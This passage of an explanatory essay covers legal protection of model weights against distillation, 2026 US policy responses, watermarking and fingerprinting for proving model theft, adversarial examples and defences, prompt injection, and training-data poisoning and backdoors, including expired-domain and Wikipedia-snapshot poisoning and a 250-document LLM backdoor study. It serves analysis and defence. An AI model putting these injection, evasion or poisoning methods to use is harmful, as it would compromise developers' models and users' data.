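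The EU also has a separate database right, which does reward investment. But in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that only investment in finding and checking existing material counts, not investment in creating the data. Training creates the weights, so they probably don't qualify, although a carefully collected training dataset might.

Even if copyright clearly covered a model's weights, it would help mainly against people who copy the file. A distilled model behaves similarly but has different weights, and the Court of Justice ruled in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) that copyright in a computer program does not protect what the program does.

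### Contracts and licences

Without a clear property right, developers rely on their terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. If a customer ignores the restriction, the company can close the account or sue for breach of contract. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a developer who buys other people's transcripts from a data vendor, as Anthropic alleges SenseTime did, may never have agreed to the terms.

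In the United States, copyright law can also override a contract claim. The lyrics website Genius suspected Google of copying its transcriptions, so it alternated straight and curly apostrophes in a pattern that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. The pattern appeared in Google's search results, but Genius lost its lawsuit. It did not own the copyright in the songs, and in 2022 an appeals court held that its contract claim was too similar to a copyright claim to stand on its own. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning could defeat claims based on AI terms of service, and note that no developer had tried to enforce such terms in court when they wrote.

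European law may be more favorable to developers here. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the Database Directive does not stop a website owner from using a contract to restrict the use of a database when neither copyright nor the database right protects it. National contract law still determines whether the restriction is valid.

Licences on public weights have a similar weakness. A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe a right. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US court allowed a programmer to enforce the conditions of an open-source licence because he owned the copyright in the code. If weights have no copyright, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the licence works only as a contract. Meta's Llama licence, for example, has required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Meta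 can enforce this against a company that accepted the terms, but it may have no claim against one that got the weights from somebody else and never agreed to them.

### What governments did in 2026

The US government has treated distillation mainly as a national security issue, which avoids some of these problems. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in Congress on 15 April, aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key features of American-owned closed models. A House committee advanced it a week later. On 23 April, the White House promised in a memorandum to share information with AI companies, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that neither step had any consequences for the copiers.

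In June, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, offered the text as an amendment to a larger bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The copier must also have bypassed access controls, used fraudulent credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid such training. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify attackers and publish their names. A government committee would then vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, and the president could freeze their American assets.

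This would give developers a narrow remedy that doesn't depend on copyright or trade secrets. It would apply only when the attackers are foreign and the model's owner is American, so it would not cover one American company distilling another's model. Models with public weights also fall outside the definition.

The definition is also broad because breaking the terms is enough to count as an attack. A Canadian researcher who trained a small model on 500 answers, paid for under her own name, could count as an attacker. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports criticism that private terms are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they vary and change often. The article suggests covering only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and publishing a summary of the evidence for each accusation. The narrower definition would still cover the campaigns Anthropic describes,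 but would spare most researchers.

The direct cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates $35 million in spending between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provides the money. The burden on American companies could be larger. Just Security warns that cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to blacklisted developers, and that full sanctions would raise hard questions for firms that have built products on Chinese public models.

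In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models and called the practice the core of their development strategy. They advised American developers to look for suspicious usage, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share information with one another. Sharing information may be the most useful, since a copier can spread its requests across several providers. But Just Security reports that antitrust law has made companies cautious about sharing, and recommends official guidance to reassure them.

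The advisory's account of what the copies contributed deserves some caution. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. It also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, also crediting advances in engineering, algorithms, data and design.

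The US government has so far threatened more penalties than it has imposed. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that, to avoid friction with Beijing, the administration declined in June to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, even though a government panel had approved the listing. In July, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the government had accused Moonshot of distilling the model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were an option. In November, the Commerce Department added companies to the list for the first time since October 2025, but Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that the investigation that led to the additions concerned chips.

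Congress had not finished its work by early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. The model-theft act was not among them. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a milder proposal from October, would have NIST and industry agree on a definition of distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

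Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US Commerce Department in July. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

### Proving where a model came from

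A model's owner can add a watermark to help prove that someone copied the model. To do this, the owner picks some strange inputs, assigns each a secret label, and trains the model to give those labels as well as do its normal job. If a suspect model later gives the same labels for those inputs, it probably came from the original. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi et al., 2018) did this with 100 abstract images and randomly chosen labels.

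Suppose a classifier has ten possible answers and its owner plants 20 secret labels. If an unrelated model has an independent 1/10 chance of matching each label, its chance of matching all 20 is (1/10)^20, or 10^-20, which is too low for coincidence to plausibly explain a full match.

If the owner draws each label at random, an unrelated model's matches with those labels are independent, even if the model gives all the strange images the same label. But if the owner labels all 20 images "frog", such a model has about a 1/10 chance of matching all of them, not 10^-20.

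A copy may also lose part of the mark. With random labels, an unrelated model would match at least 12 of the 20 only about six times in 100 million, so 12 matches would be strong evidence of copying. Six matches would not be strong evidence, because an unrelated model reaches six or more about 1.1% of the time. An owner who tested 1,000 unrelated public models would wrongly suspect about 11 of them.

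### How well marks survive

Someone who has stolen the weights can train the model further to weaken the watermark. Adi and colleagues found that watermarks present from the start of training survived this better than those added to a finished model. But such tests show robustness only to the attacks they include. Lukas and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, tried a wide range of removal methods on schemes whose inventors had claimed robustness, and found that none were robust in practice.

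Distillation is often a bigger problem, because the copier never has to handle the marked weights. The copier sends ordinary inputs, which may not include the secret ones, so the student model may never learn the strange labels. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2021) addresses this by making the model use the same internal features for the watermark and its normal task, so that copying the task tends to copy the watermark too. In the paper's experiments, an owner could claim a copy with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries, and watermarking lowered the original model's accuracy by less than 0.81 percentage points on average.

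Another method, DAWN, marks the answers instead of the model. The service deliberately answers fewer than 0.5% of queries wrongly and records those errors, so that the owner can recognize a model trained on its answers. In a service with a million honest queries, though, up to 5,000 answers could be wrong. That might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but a hospital should not accept it.

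A language model's owner can watermark its output by using a secret key to slightly favour some of the plausible next tokens, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected that a model had been trained on watermarked text even when that text made up only 5% of the training data, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. A copier could try to weaken the pattern by having another model paraphrase the answers before training on them.

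### Fingerprints and false claims

An owner who did not plant a watermark can look for a fingerprint, a trait the model already has, such as an unusual pattern in the weights or a particular set of mistakes. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced a method that uses the training data instead. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary, the line between one answer and another, away from the examples it learned from. The owner measures how far their private training examples lie from the suspect model's boundary, then does the same for examples they did not train on. If the private examples are consistently further away, the suspect has probably learned from them, directly or through the original model.

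Dataset inference needed only 50 private examples to support a claim of theft with more than 99% confidence, and the owner doesn't have to alter the model. But *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2023) found that it could wrongly identify a model as stolen when that model was trained on different examples from the same source. A hospital could therefore falsely accuse another that had independently collected similar X-rays. A copier could also escape detection by training the copy to resist deceptive inputs, which changes the distances the method measures.

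A dishonest owner could falsely claim that someone else's model is a copy of their own. They could show it 20 unusual images, record its outputs, and present those as secret labels, so every label would match. To prevent this, the owner can publish a cryptographic commitment when releasing their model. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the labels but would no longer match them if anyone changed them later.

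A commitment proves when the accuser chose the inputs, but not that they chose them honestly. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024) describes how an accuser can prepare inputs that mislead many independently trained models in the same way, then commit to those inputs in advance. The attack worked against several kinds of ownership test, including in an experiment on Amazon's commercial image recognition service. The 10^-20 probability of a chance match doesn't apply to such inputs, because the accuser designed them to produce a match. Having a neutral expert check how the accuser made the inputs would be a better safeguard than requiring more matches.

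In 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. The Chinese team behind an earlier public model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, said Llama3-V was a copy of it. The team had trained their model to read characters on ancient bamboo slips held at Tsinghua University, using scans they had not published. Llama3-V could also read the characters, and it made similar mistakes. The two students apologised and said the third developer had written the code, and the developers withdrew the model. MiniCPM's weights were already public, so nobody had needed to steal them. The complaint was that the developers had presented another team's work as their own.

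## Inputs crafted to make a model err

A spammer can often get an email past a spam filter by changing the email so that the filter misclassifies it. The spammer needs only that one error, not a copy of the filter.

Researchers usually study a narrow version of this attack. Take an input x whose right answer is y, and write f(x) for the model's answer. The attacker looks for a change d such that

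f(x + d) ≠ y, and the size of d is at most e

The limit e is meant to be so small that a person would see no difference between x and x + d. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the changed input an adversarial example. For photographs, one common limit lets each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, change by at most 8. Another common limit caps the total change across the picture. A targeted attack must make the model give one particular wrong answer, which is harder than making it give just any wrong answer.

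### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a spam filter multiplies each of 1,000 features of an email by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and blocks the email if the score is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1, so changing one feature shifts the score by at most 0.001.

But the attacker can choose the direction of every change. Lowering each feature with a positive weight and raising each one with a negative weight lowers the score by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. An email that scored 0.7 now scores −0.3 and gets through. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.03. A model that copes well with random noise can therefore still be easy to fool on purpose.

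The possible shift also grows with the number of features. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 colour values, so an attacker can combine many tiny changes.

### Finding the change

In a neural network, the effect of a feature depends on all the others, so there is no fixed weight to look up. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate the gradient instead. This tells them how quickly the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, would rise as each input value rises. The simplest attack moves every value by e in whichever direction increases the loss:

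x + e × sign(gradient)

The gradient changes as the input changes, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient at each one. Athalye and colleagues used 100 to 10,000 steps.

An attacker without the weights needs another way to learn which changes to an input push the model toward an error. If the service returns a score, they can change one feature at a time slightly and measure the change in score. With 1,000 features, that takes 1,001 queries for a single step, though other methods need fewer. If the service returns only a final answer, the attacker has to search for the points where the answer flips. An attacker can also craft the input on a similar model of their own and hope that it causes the target to err too.

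Researchers focus mostly on white-box attacks, but few of the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed gave outsiders the access these attacks require.

### Adversarial training and its price

The best-tested defence is to train the model on adversarial examples. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training data as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for weights that do this even after an attacker has made each example as hard as the limit allows:

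minimise over the weights: the average of [ the maximum over d, with size at most e, of loss(f(x + d), y) ]

The developer alternates between the two parts. An attack finds a bad d for each training example, then a training step adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered example right. Each step of the attack takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly 11 times as much computing as ordinary training.

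Adversarially trained models also tend to be worse at their normal task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with normally trained ones. The last column shows the average accuracy lost relative to a normally trained model of the same or a similar design.

| Task | Limit on the change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Points lost on ordinary images |
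|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 per colour value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 0.5 in total | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 8/255 per colour value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | 4/255 per colour value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

About half of these comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points.

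The best models do better than these averages. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, the top model gets 93.68% of ordinary images right and 73.71% under attack. A normally trained model on the same list scores 94.78% and 0.0%. The gap of about one percentage point on ordinary images understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the robust model is a much larger network and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, while the standard training set has 50,000. Bunzel puts the best normal model at 99.5%, almost six points ahead of the robust model. On the harder CIFAR-100 task, RobustBench's top model scores 75.22% on ordinary images and 42.66% under attack.

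The amount of computing required may fall. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the top CIFAR-10 model, also describes a smaller one that beat the previous record by about a point with less than a third of the computing.

An owner who accepts this drawback gets protection only against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that a model trained to resist small changes to each colour value has only limited resistance to changes measured in other ways. It is probably even less resistant to cropping the picture or swapping the logo.

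### Defences that only hide the gradient

The strongest attacks follow the gradient, so many researchers have tried to make it useless. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one decimal place before the model sees it. Changing a pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 has no effect, since both round to 0.4. The calculated gradient is therefore zero, and an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. But changing the pixel from 0.42 to 0.46 still turns a 0.4 into a 0.5 and changes the model's score. The harmful inputs still exist, and the defence has only removed the gradient that attacks use to find them.

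An attacker can recover the directions by keeping the rounding when running the model and ignoring it when calculating the gradient. Rounded pixels are close to the originals, so the calculated gradient is slightly wrong but still usable. If a defence alters its inputs at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations. Some defences process the input repeatedly until the gradient vanishes or becomes enormous, and the attacker can overcome this by rewriting the problem in terms of different variables.

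Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that were said to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely, leaving accuracy between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh, leaving its accuracy at 55%. Adversarial training doesn't hide the gradient, and a model trained that way still classified 47% of attacked images correctly.

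The paper lists warning signs that an owner can look for before paying for a defence. One is that attackers without the weights do better than attackers who have them. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. A third is that an attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack should always succeed because it can replace the whole picture, so if it fails, the cause is something other than the model's robustness.

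Defences' scores still fall when somebody tries a better attack. RobustBench lists a 2021 defence that kept 71.28% accuracy in the standard test but 64.20% against a stronger attack. A stronger attack also reduced the second-placed CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, which is why it isn't first.

### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among the web pages that a commercial phishing detector examined in July 2022. Phishing pages imitate a company's site to steal passwords. The detector used several image classifiers to look for logos, login forms and other signs, and sent a page to a human analyst when it was uncertain.

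The researchers limited the search to the 40 sites that phishers imitated most. The detector had given uncertain results for 9,174 out of hundreds of thousands of pages. Two of the researchers checked these one at a time for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. Most of the other pages they checked had produced uncertain results for reasons other than an attack, such as a new logo.

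The phishers behind the 100 candidates used simple tricks that don't require computing a gradient. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. They left the name out of 16 pages and the logo out of 13. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used blurring and stretching for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't be certain that no attacker used one, because a finished page doesn't show how it was designed. A bigger problem is that the sample includes only pages the detector classified with low confidence. An attack that led the detector to classify a page as harmless with high confidence would never have reached an analyst. The study is good evidence that crude tricks are common and partly effective, but it provides little evidence of how often sophisticated attacks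 succeed.

The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This is weak evidence too, since many attacks go unnoticed or unpublished, and someone reporting that a model had approved a fraudulent payment might have described it only as fraud.

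Stronger evidence comes from a 2021 competition in which attackers succeeded without gradients. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors while keeping the pages' appearance unchanged. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, made only 320 queries and relied on their detailed knowledge of how web pages work. One person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. If a few hundred queries and some expertise are enough, a criminal has little reason to try anything more elaborate.

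Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in 2022. He argued that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious common trace, not calculating an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got past its detectors.

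A Microsoft team had reached much the same view after examining deployed systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) found unsophisticated attacks more likely than crafted examples and just as hard to stop. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with full knowledge of the system. A service that stops answering after several suspicious inputs can therefore cut off an attacker before an attack succeeds.

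### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build robust models. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If every error costs the same, the robust model is better when

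z < A × p

If attacks make up 1% of the inputs to an ordinary model with 95% accuracy, a defense is worth using only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 points. The average loss in the first row of Bunzel's results is 7.6 points, so attacks would have to make up about 8% of inputs to justify a defense with that loss.

A successful attack often costs much more than an ordinary mistake. If attacks are 1% of inputs and the robust model loses 7.6 points of accuracy, the model is worth using when an attack costs about nine times as much as an ordinary error. This assumes that the robust model stops nearly every attack, but the models in that row classified only 53.4% of attacked images correctly. At that accuracy, an attack has to cost about 14 times as much as an ordinary error. A bank that loses $5,000 to a fraudulent payment and $20 to a false alarm is well above this threshold, while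 a shop that sorts its product photographs is far below it.

These sums leave out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount of computing. Using a ten-step attack in training adds far less than that, so their estimate probably describes the most ambitious models better than typical ones.

The paper rates black-box and grey-box evasion as realistic and white-box evasion as impractical for an average company. These ratings and the attack rates behind them are the researchers' own judgement. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also think a robust model is useful when customers can take the product apart. The antivirus company Cylance shipped its detector to customers, and outsiders could work out which pieces of text made it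 more likely to rate a file as safe, then add them to malicious files. Raff and colleagues considered robust training one of the few workable remedies.

For most other companies, they recommend cheaper measures. An owner can require customers to register before using the model, retrain it regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of its answers. These checks also give the owner an estimate of p, which is otherwise usually a guess.

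### Intrusion detectors

Network intrusion detectors watch a company's traffic for signs of a break-in. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a draft for comment, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue that most of the attacks on these detectors in the literature would fail outside a laboratory, even though the detectors look like an obvious target because everyone they are meant to catch is hostile.

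An outsider trying to fool the detector faces several constraints, hardly any of which apply to someone altering a photograph. They can't query the detector, because its alerts go to the company's own staff. They also can't edit the numbers the model receives, only the network packets from which the detector calculates features such as connection length or the average gap between packets. These features depend on one another, and some describe the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. The altered traffic also has to remain valid and still do its damage.

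The draft identifies three approaches that are at least partly feasible, each with a serious drawback. Attackers can pad their packets blindly, but this sometimes makes them easier to detect. They can try to infer the detector's reactions from traces such as response times, but these also vary for unrelated reasons. They can also train their own detector and practise on it, but the study that did this gave the attacker half of the target's training data.

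Retraining weakened even a white-box attack in an experiment on three kinds of detector. Attacks using gradients from the same day sharply reduced accuracy, but when the same gradients were used after one day's retraining, all three detectors were back above 90% accuracy. The experiment covered only three days of data from 2018, and retraining would not hinder an attacker who could get fresh gradients every day. It is still an obstacle that adds little expense, since many companies have to retrain anyway to keep up with changes in their traffic.

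A simpler model may also help. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), another draft by the same researchers, reports tests of about 2,200 configurations of intrusion detectors. Networks with fewer layers were harder to fool, and adding features beyond about 30 made attacks easier, as the spam example would suggest. The paper reports that a small, simple network resisted attacks better than deep ones with adversarial training, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic. With 30 features, a network with one hidden layer reached 99.94% accuracy on that traffic after eight seconds of training, while one with five layers reached almost 100% after 31 seconds.

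### Why crude attacks still count

Evasion is still a practical concern. A phishing victim loses the same password whether the phisher gets past the detector by blurring a logo or by calculating a gradient. The phishing study found plenty of evasion under the broader definition, which includes any change that gets the attacker the answer they want.

Crude evasion and imperceptible changes call for different defences. Adversarial training protects against changes too small to notice, but a phisher can crop a logo or leave it out, because a page only has to fool a hurried customer. An owner who adopts adversarial training because crude evasion is common has combined the probability of one attack with the harm from another.

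The cost of a sophisticated attack may also be falling. Berlin's argument depended on the engineering being expensive, but models that could break into Hugging Face could probably also build a tool for evading detectors, whether or not criminals are using them this way yet. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest route if companies improve only their other defences, and suggest that companies at least include robustness in their long-term plans.

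### Four systems

Spammers attack spam filters constantly. They earn money from every batch that gets through, they write the whole input, and they can open an account with the email provider to see what arrives. The loss from one message is usually small, but spammers send a great many. Protection is clearly worth buying, although a model that resists tiny changes would do little against someone who can rewrite the entire email.

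Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's defence against spam. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth examines the content, and most research on attacks targets this layer. A spammer has to get past all four and usually can't tell which one stopped them. Raff and colleagues play down an attack on the email filter of the security company Proofpoint for a similar reason. Somebody built a copy of the filter and practised on it, but the company's other checks still worked.

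A face-recognition gate at a secure building is attacked far less often, but each attack could be very expensive. If one attempt in 10,000 is hostile and a break-in costs $1 million, the expected loss is $100 per attempt, which justifies a good deal of protection. The attacker has to stand in front of a camera and be mistaken for a particular employee, which is harder than not being recognised. Evtimov and colleagues found that physical objects designed to fool a vision system tend to work in only some video frames, so checking several frames makes the attack harder.

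The owner may still be better off spending the money on something other than a robust model. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face check, and issued $77 million in fraudulent invoices. Adversarial training would probably not have stopped them, because the fake faces were not small changes to real inputs. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, and the equivalent for a gate would be a badge and a guard.

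Making a model miss a tumour in a medical scan could do serious harm, but few people have both a reason to do this and the means. The attacker would have to alter the scan between the scanner and the model, and Raff and colleagues point out that altering the patient's record would have the same effect with less effort. A defence that makes the model less accurate would harm patients every day. If a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year and adversarial training lowers the model's accuracy by 7.6 points, the average drop for small photographs, the hospital gets 760 more readings wrong. It would need to expect hundreds of attacks a year to justify that. Protection could be justified if a clinic sends its own scans to an insurer's model that decides what to pay for, because the clinic would then control the input and profit from a wrong answer.

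A crop-yield forecaster that a grain company runs for its own planning faces little risk of attack. It uses satellite images and weather records, which outsiders can't easily alter, and few outsiders would know it exists. A bad forecast might cost the company money, but bad weather is much more likely to cause one than an attacker is. As with the medical reader, the risk depends on how the owner uses the model. If an insurer used the same forecasts to set farmers' compensation for poor harvests, and the farmers supplied some of the data, they would have a motive and a way to influence the result.

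### Instructions to language models

Attacks on language models are common and require no mathematics. A language model receives one stream of text containing its owner's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has to read, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text. A user can word a request to bypass the owner's restrictions. Someone else can hide instructions in a web page or email that the model later reads on a user's behalf.

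The attacker doesn't have to keep the change small, because nobody compares the request with an innocent original. The limit e, which defines the problem in most research on images, therefore has no obvious equivalent here. Anyone who can type can try an attack, and the reply usually shows at once whether it worked.

The 2026 campaigns to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, for example, involved thousands of such attempts.

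Defences can make attacks much less likely to succeed, but attackers can keep trying. Even at the 0.2% success rate OpenAI measured with its updated safeguards, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

The harm that crafted inputs can do depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that recommends films can embarrass its owner, while an assistant with access to a company's email and bank account could leak secrets or send money to a stranger. The owner of such an assistant should assume that somebody will eventually fool it, and require a person to approve any payment.

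## Poisoned training data and tampered models

Attacks with crafted inputs exploit a model that has learned what its owner wanted. An attacker can also act earlier and make the model itself faulty by altering its training data or the files that store its trained weights.

### Broken models and backdoored ones

Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. If a spammer gets enough spam labeled "legitimate" into a filter's training data, the filter learns to let spam through. The owner will probably notice, because the new model scores worse than the old one on test emails the spammer can't alter. The owner can then go back to the old model.

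Measuring accuracy can miss a backdoor. Suppose the spammer adds 200 training messages containing the phrase "blue heron invoice", all labeled "legitimate". The filter learns to associate the phrase with legitimate email. Hardly anybody else writes it, so accuracy on ordinary email stays the same, but the spammer can now get a message through by including it. An owner who doesn't know the phrase has no reason to test it. Triggers can also be subtler. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists writing styles and imperceptible image patterns among those that researchers have used.

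Poisoning can also help with other attacks. Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoned data made it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training set.

### Which pipelines an outsider can reach

| Source | How an outsider gets in | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Publishes pages, edits a wiki or buys an expired domain | The attacker can't be sure which developers will collect the page |
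| User feedback | Opens accounts and submits ratings or reports | The owner can limit how much each account counts |
| Live traffic used for retraining | Uses the service like any customer | The owner can test each new version before using it |
| Purchased labels | Gets a job with the labelling company, or bribes someone who has one | The owner can pay several people to label the same item |
| Downloaded base model | Poisons or alters the model before the owner downloads it | The owner has to choose that model |

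A model trained once on a company's own records has none of these openings. Only an insider or an intruder could poison the shop chain's sales forecaster, and either could do more damage by targeting the customer records. But the data a company keeps private may come from outside. Some of the owners in the 2023 survey had collected theirs from public sources.

Regular retraining is an easy defense against evasion, but if the new data comes from users, it gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the model. Suppose 80,000 honest people send a spam filter 100,000 reports a day. A spammer who sends 100 reports a day from each of 500 accounts supplies a third of the total. If the owner counts only one report per account per day, the spammer's share falls to 0.6%, and the spammer would need 40,000 accounts to get back to a third. This limit also discards 20,000 honest reports a day.

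### Poisoning web data for $60

Most research on poisoning assumes an attacker can already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could alter the large datasets that developers use.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the images take up too much storage or belong to other people. Everyone who uses such a list has to download the images again. Some of the domains expire, and anyone can then buy one and put different images at the old addresses. Researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 408 million images.

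Large networks tolerate many random errors in their training data, but an attacker who chooses the errors may need to alter only a tiny fraction of it. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) caused the trained model to misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Replacing the same number could make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time. Researchers also bought some expired domains and logged the requests, which revealed over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

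Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site. Wikipedia made these twice a month and copied the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out when the snapshot would reach an article, usually to within half an hour, and edit the article just before then. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer removed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, although they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that. The median across the other languages they examined was 8.2%.

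They found no sign that anyone had used the first method. In one dataset, a single domain had changed owners and begun serving different images, which were advertisements. The search covered only two datasets and is several years old, so it is modest evidence that such attacks were rare.

### Why 250 documents matter

If an attacker needs only a fixed number of documents to poison a language model, a larger training set doesn't make the attack more work. An attacker who needs 250 documents writes the same 250 whether the training set holds 250,000 documents or 250 million, and has more places to put them in the larger set because it draws on more websites. Studies used to assume that the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, since 0.1% of 250 million documents is 250,000.

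*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters. The study, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, used 72 language models trained from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models generally got proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

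The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model. They trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, so an attacker could try to get hired by one, although Souly and colleagues say the feasibility of this is less well studied.

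The backdoor in the pretraining experiment only made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents can plant something dangerous. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive safety training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The fine-tuning backdoor was more harmful, but planting it requires access to fine-tuning data, which developers can control more tightly than the web. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the study makes poisoning more plausible without proving that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data.

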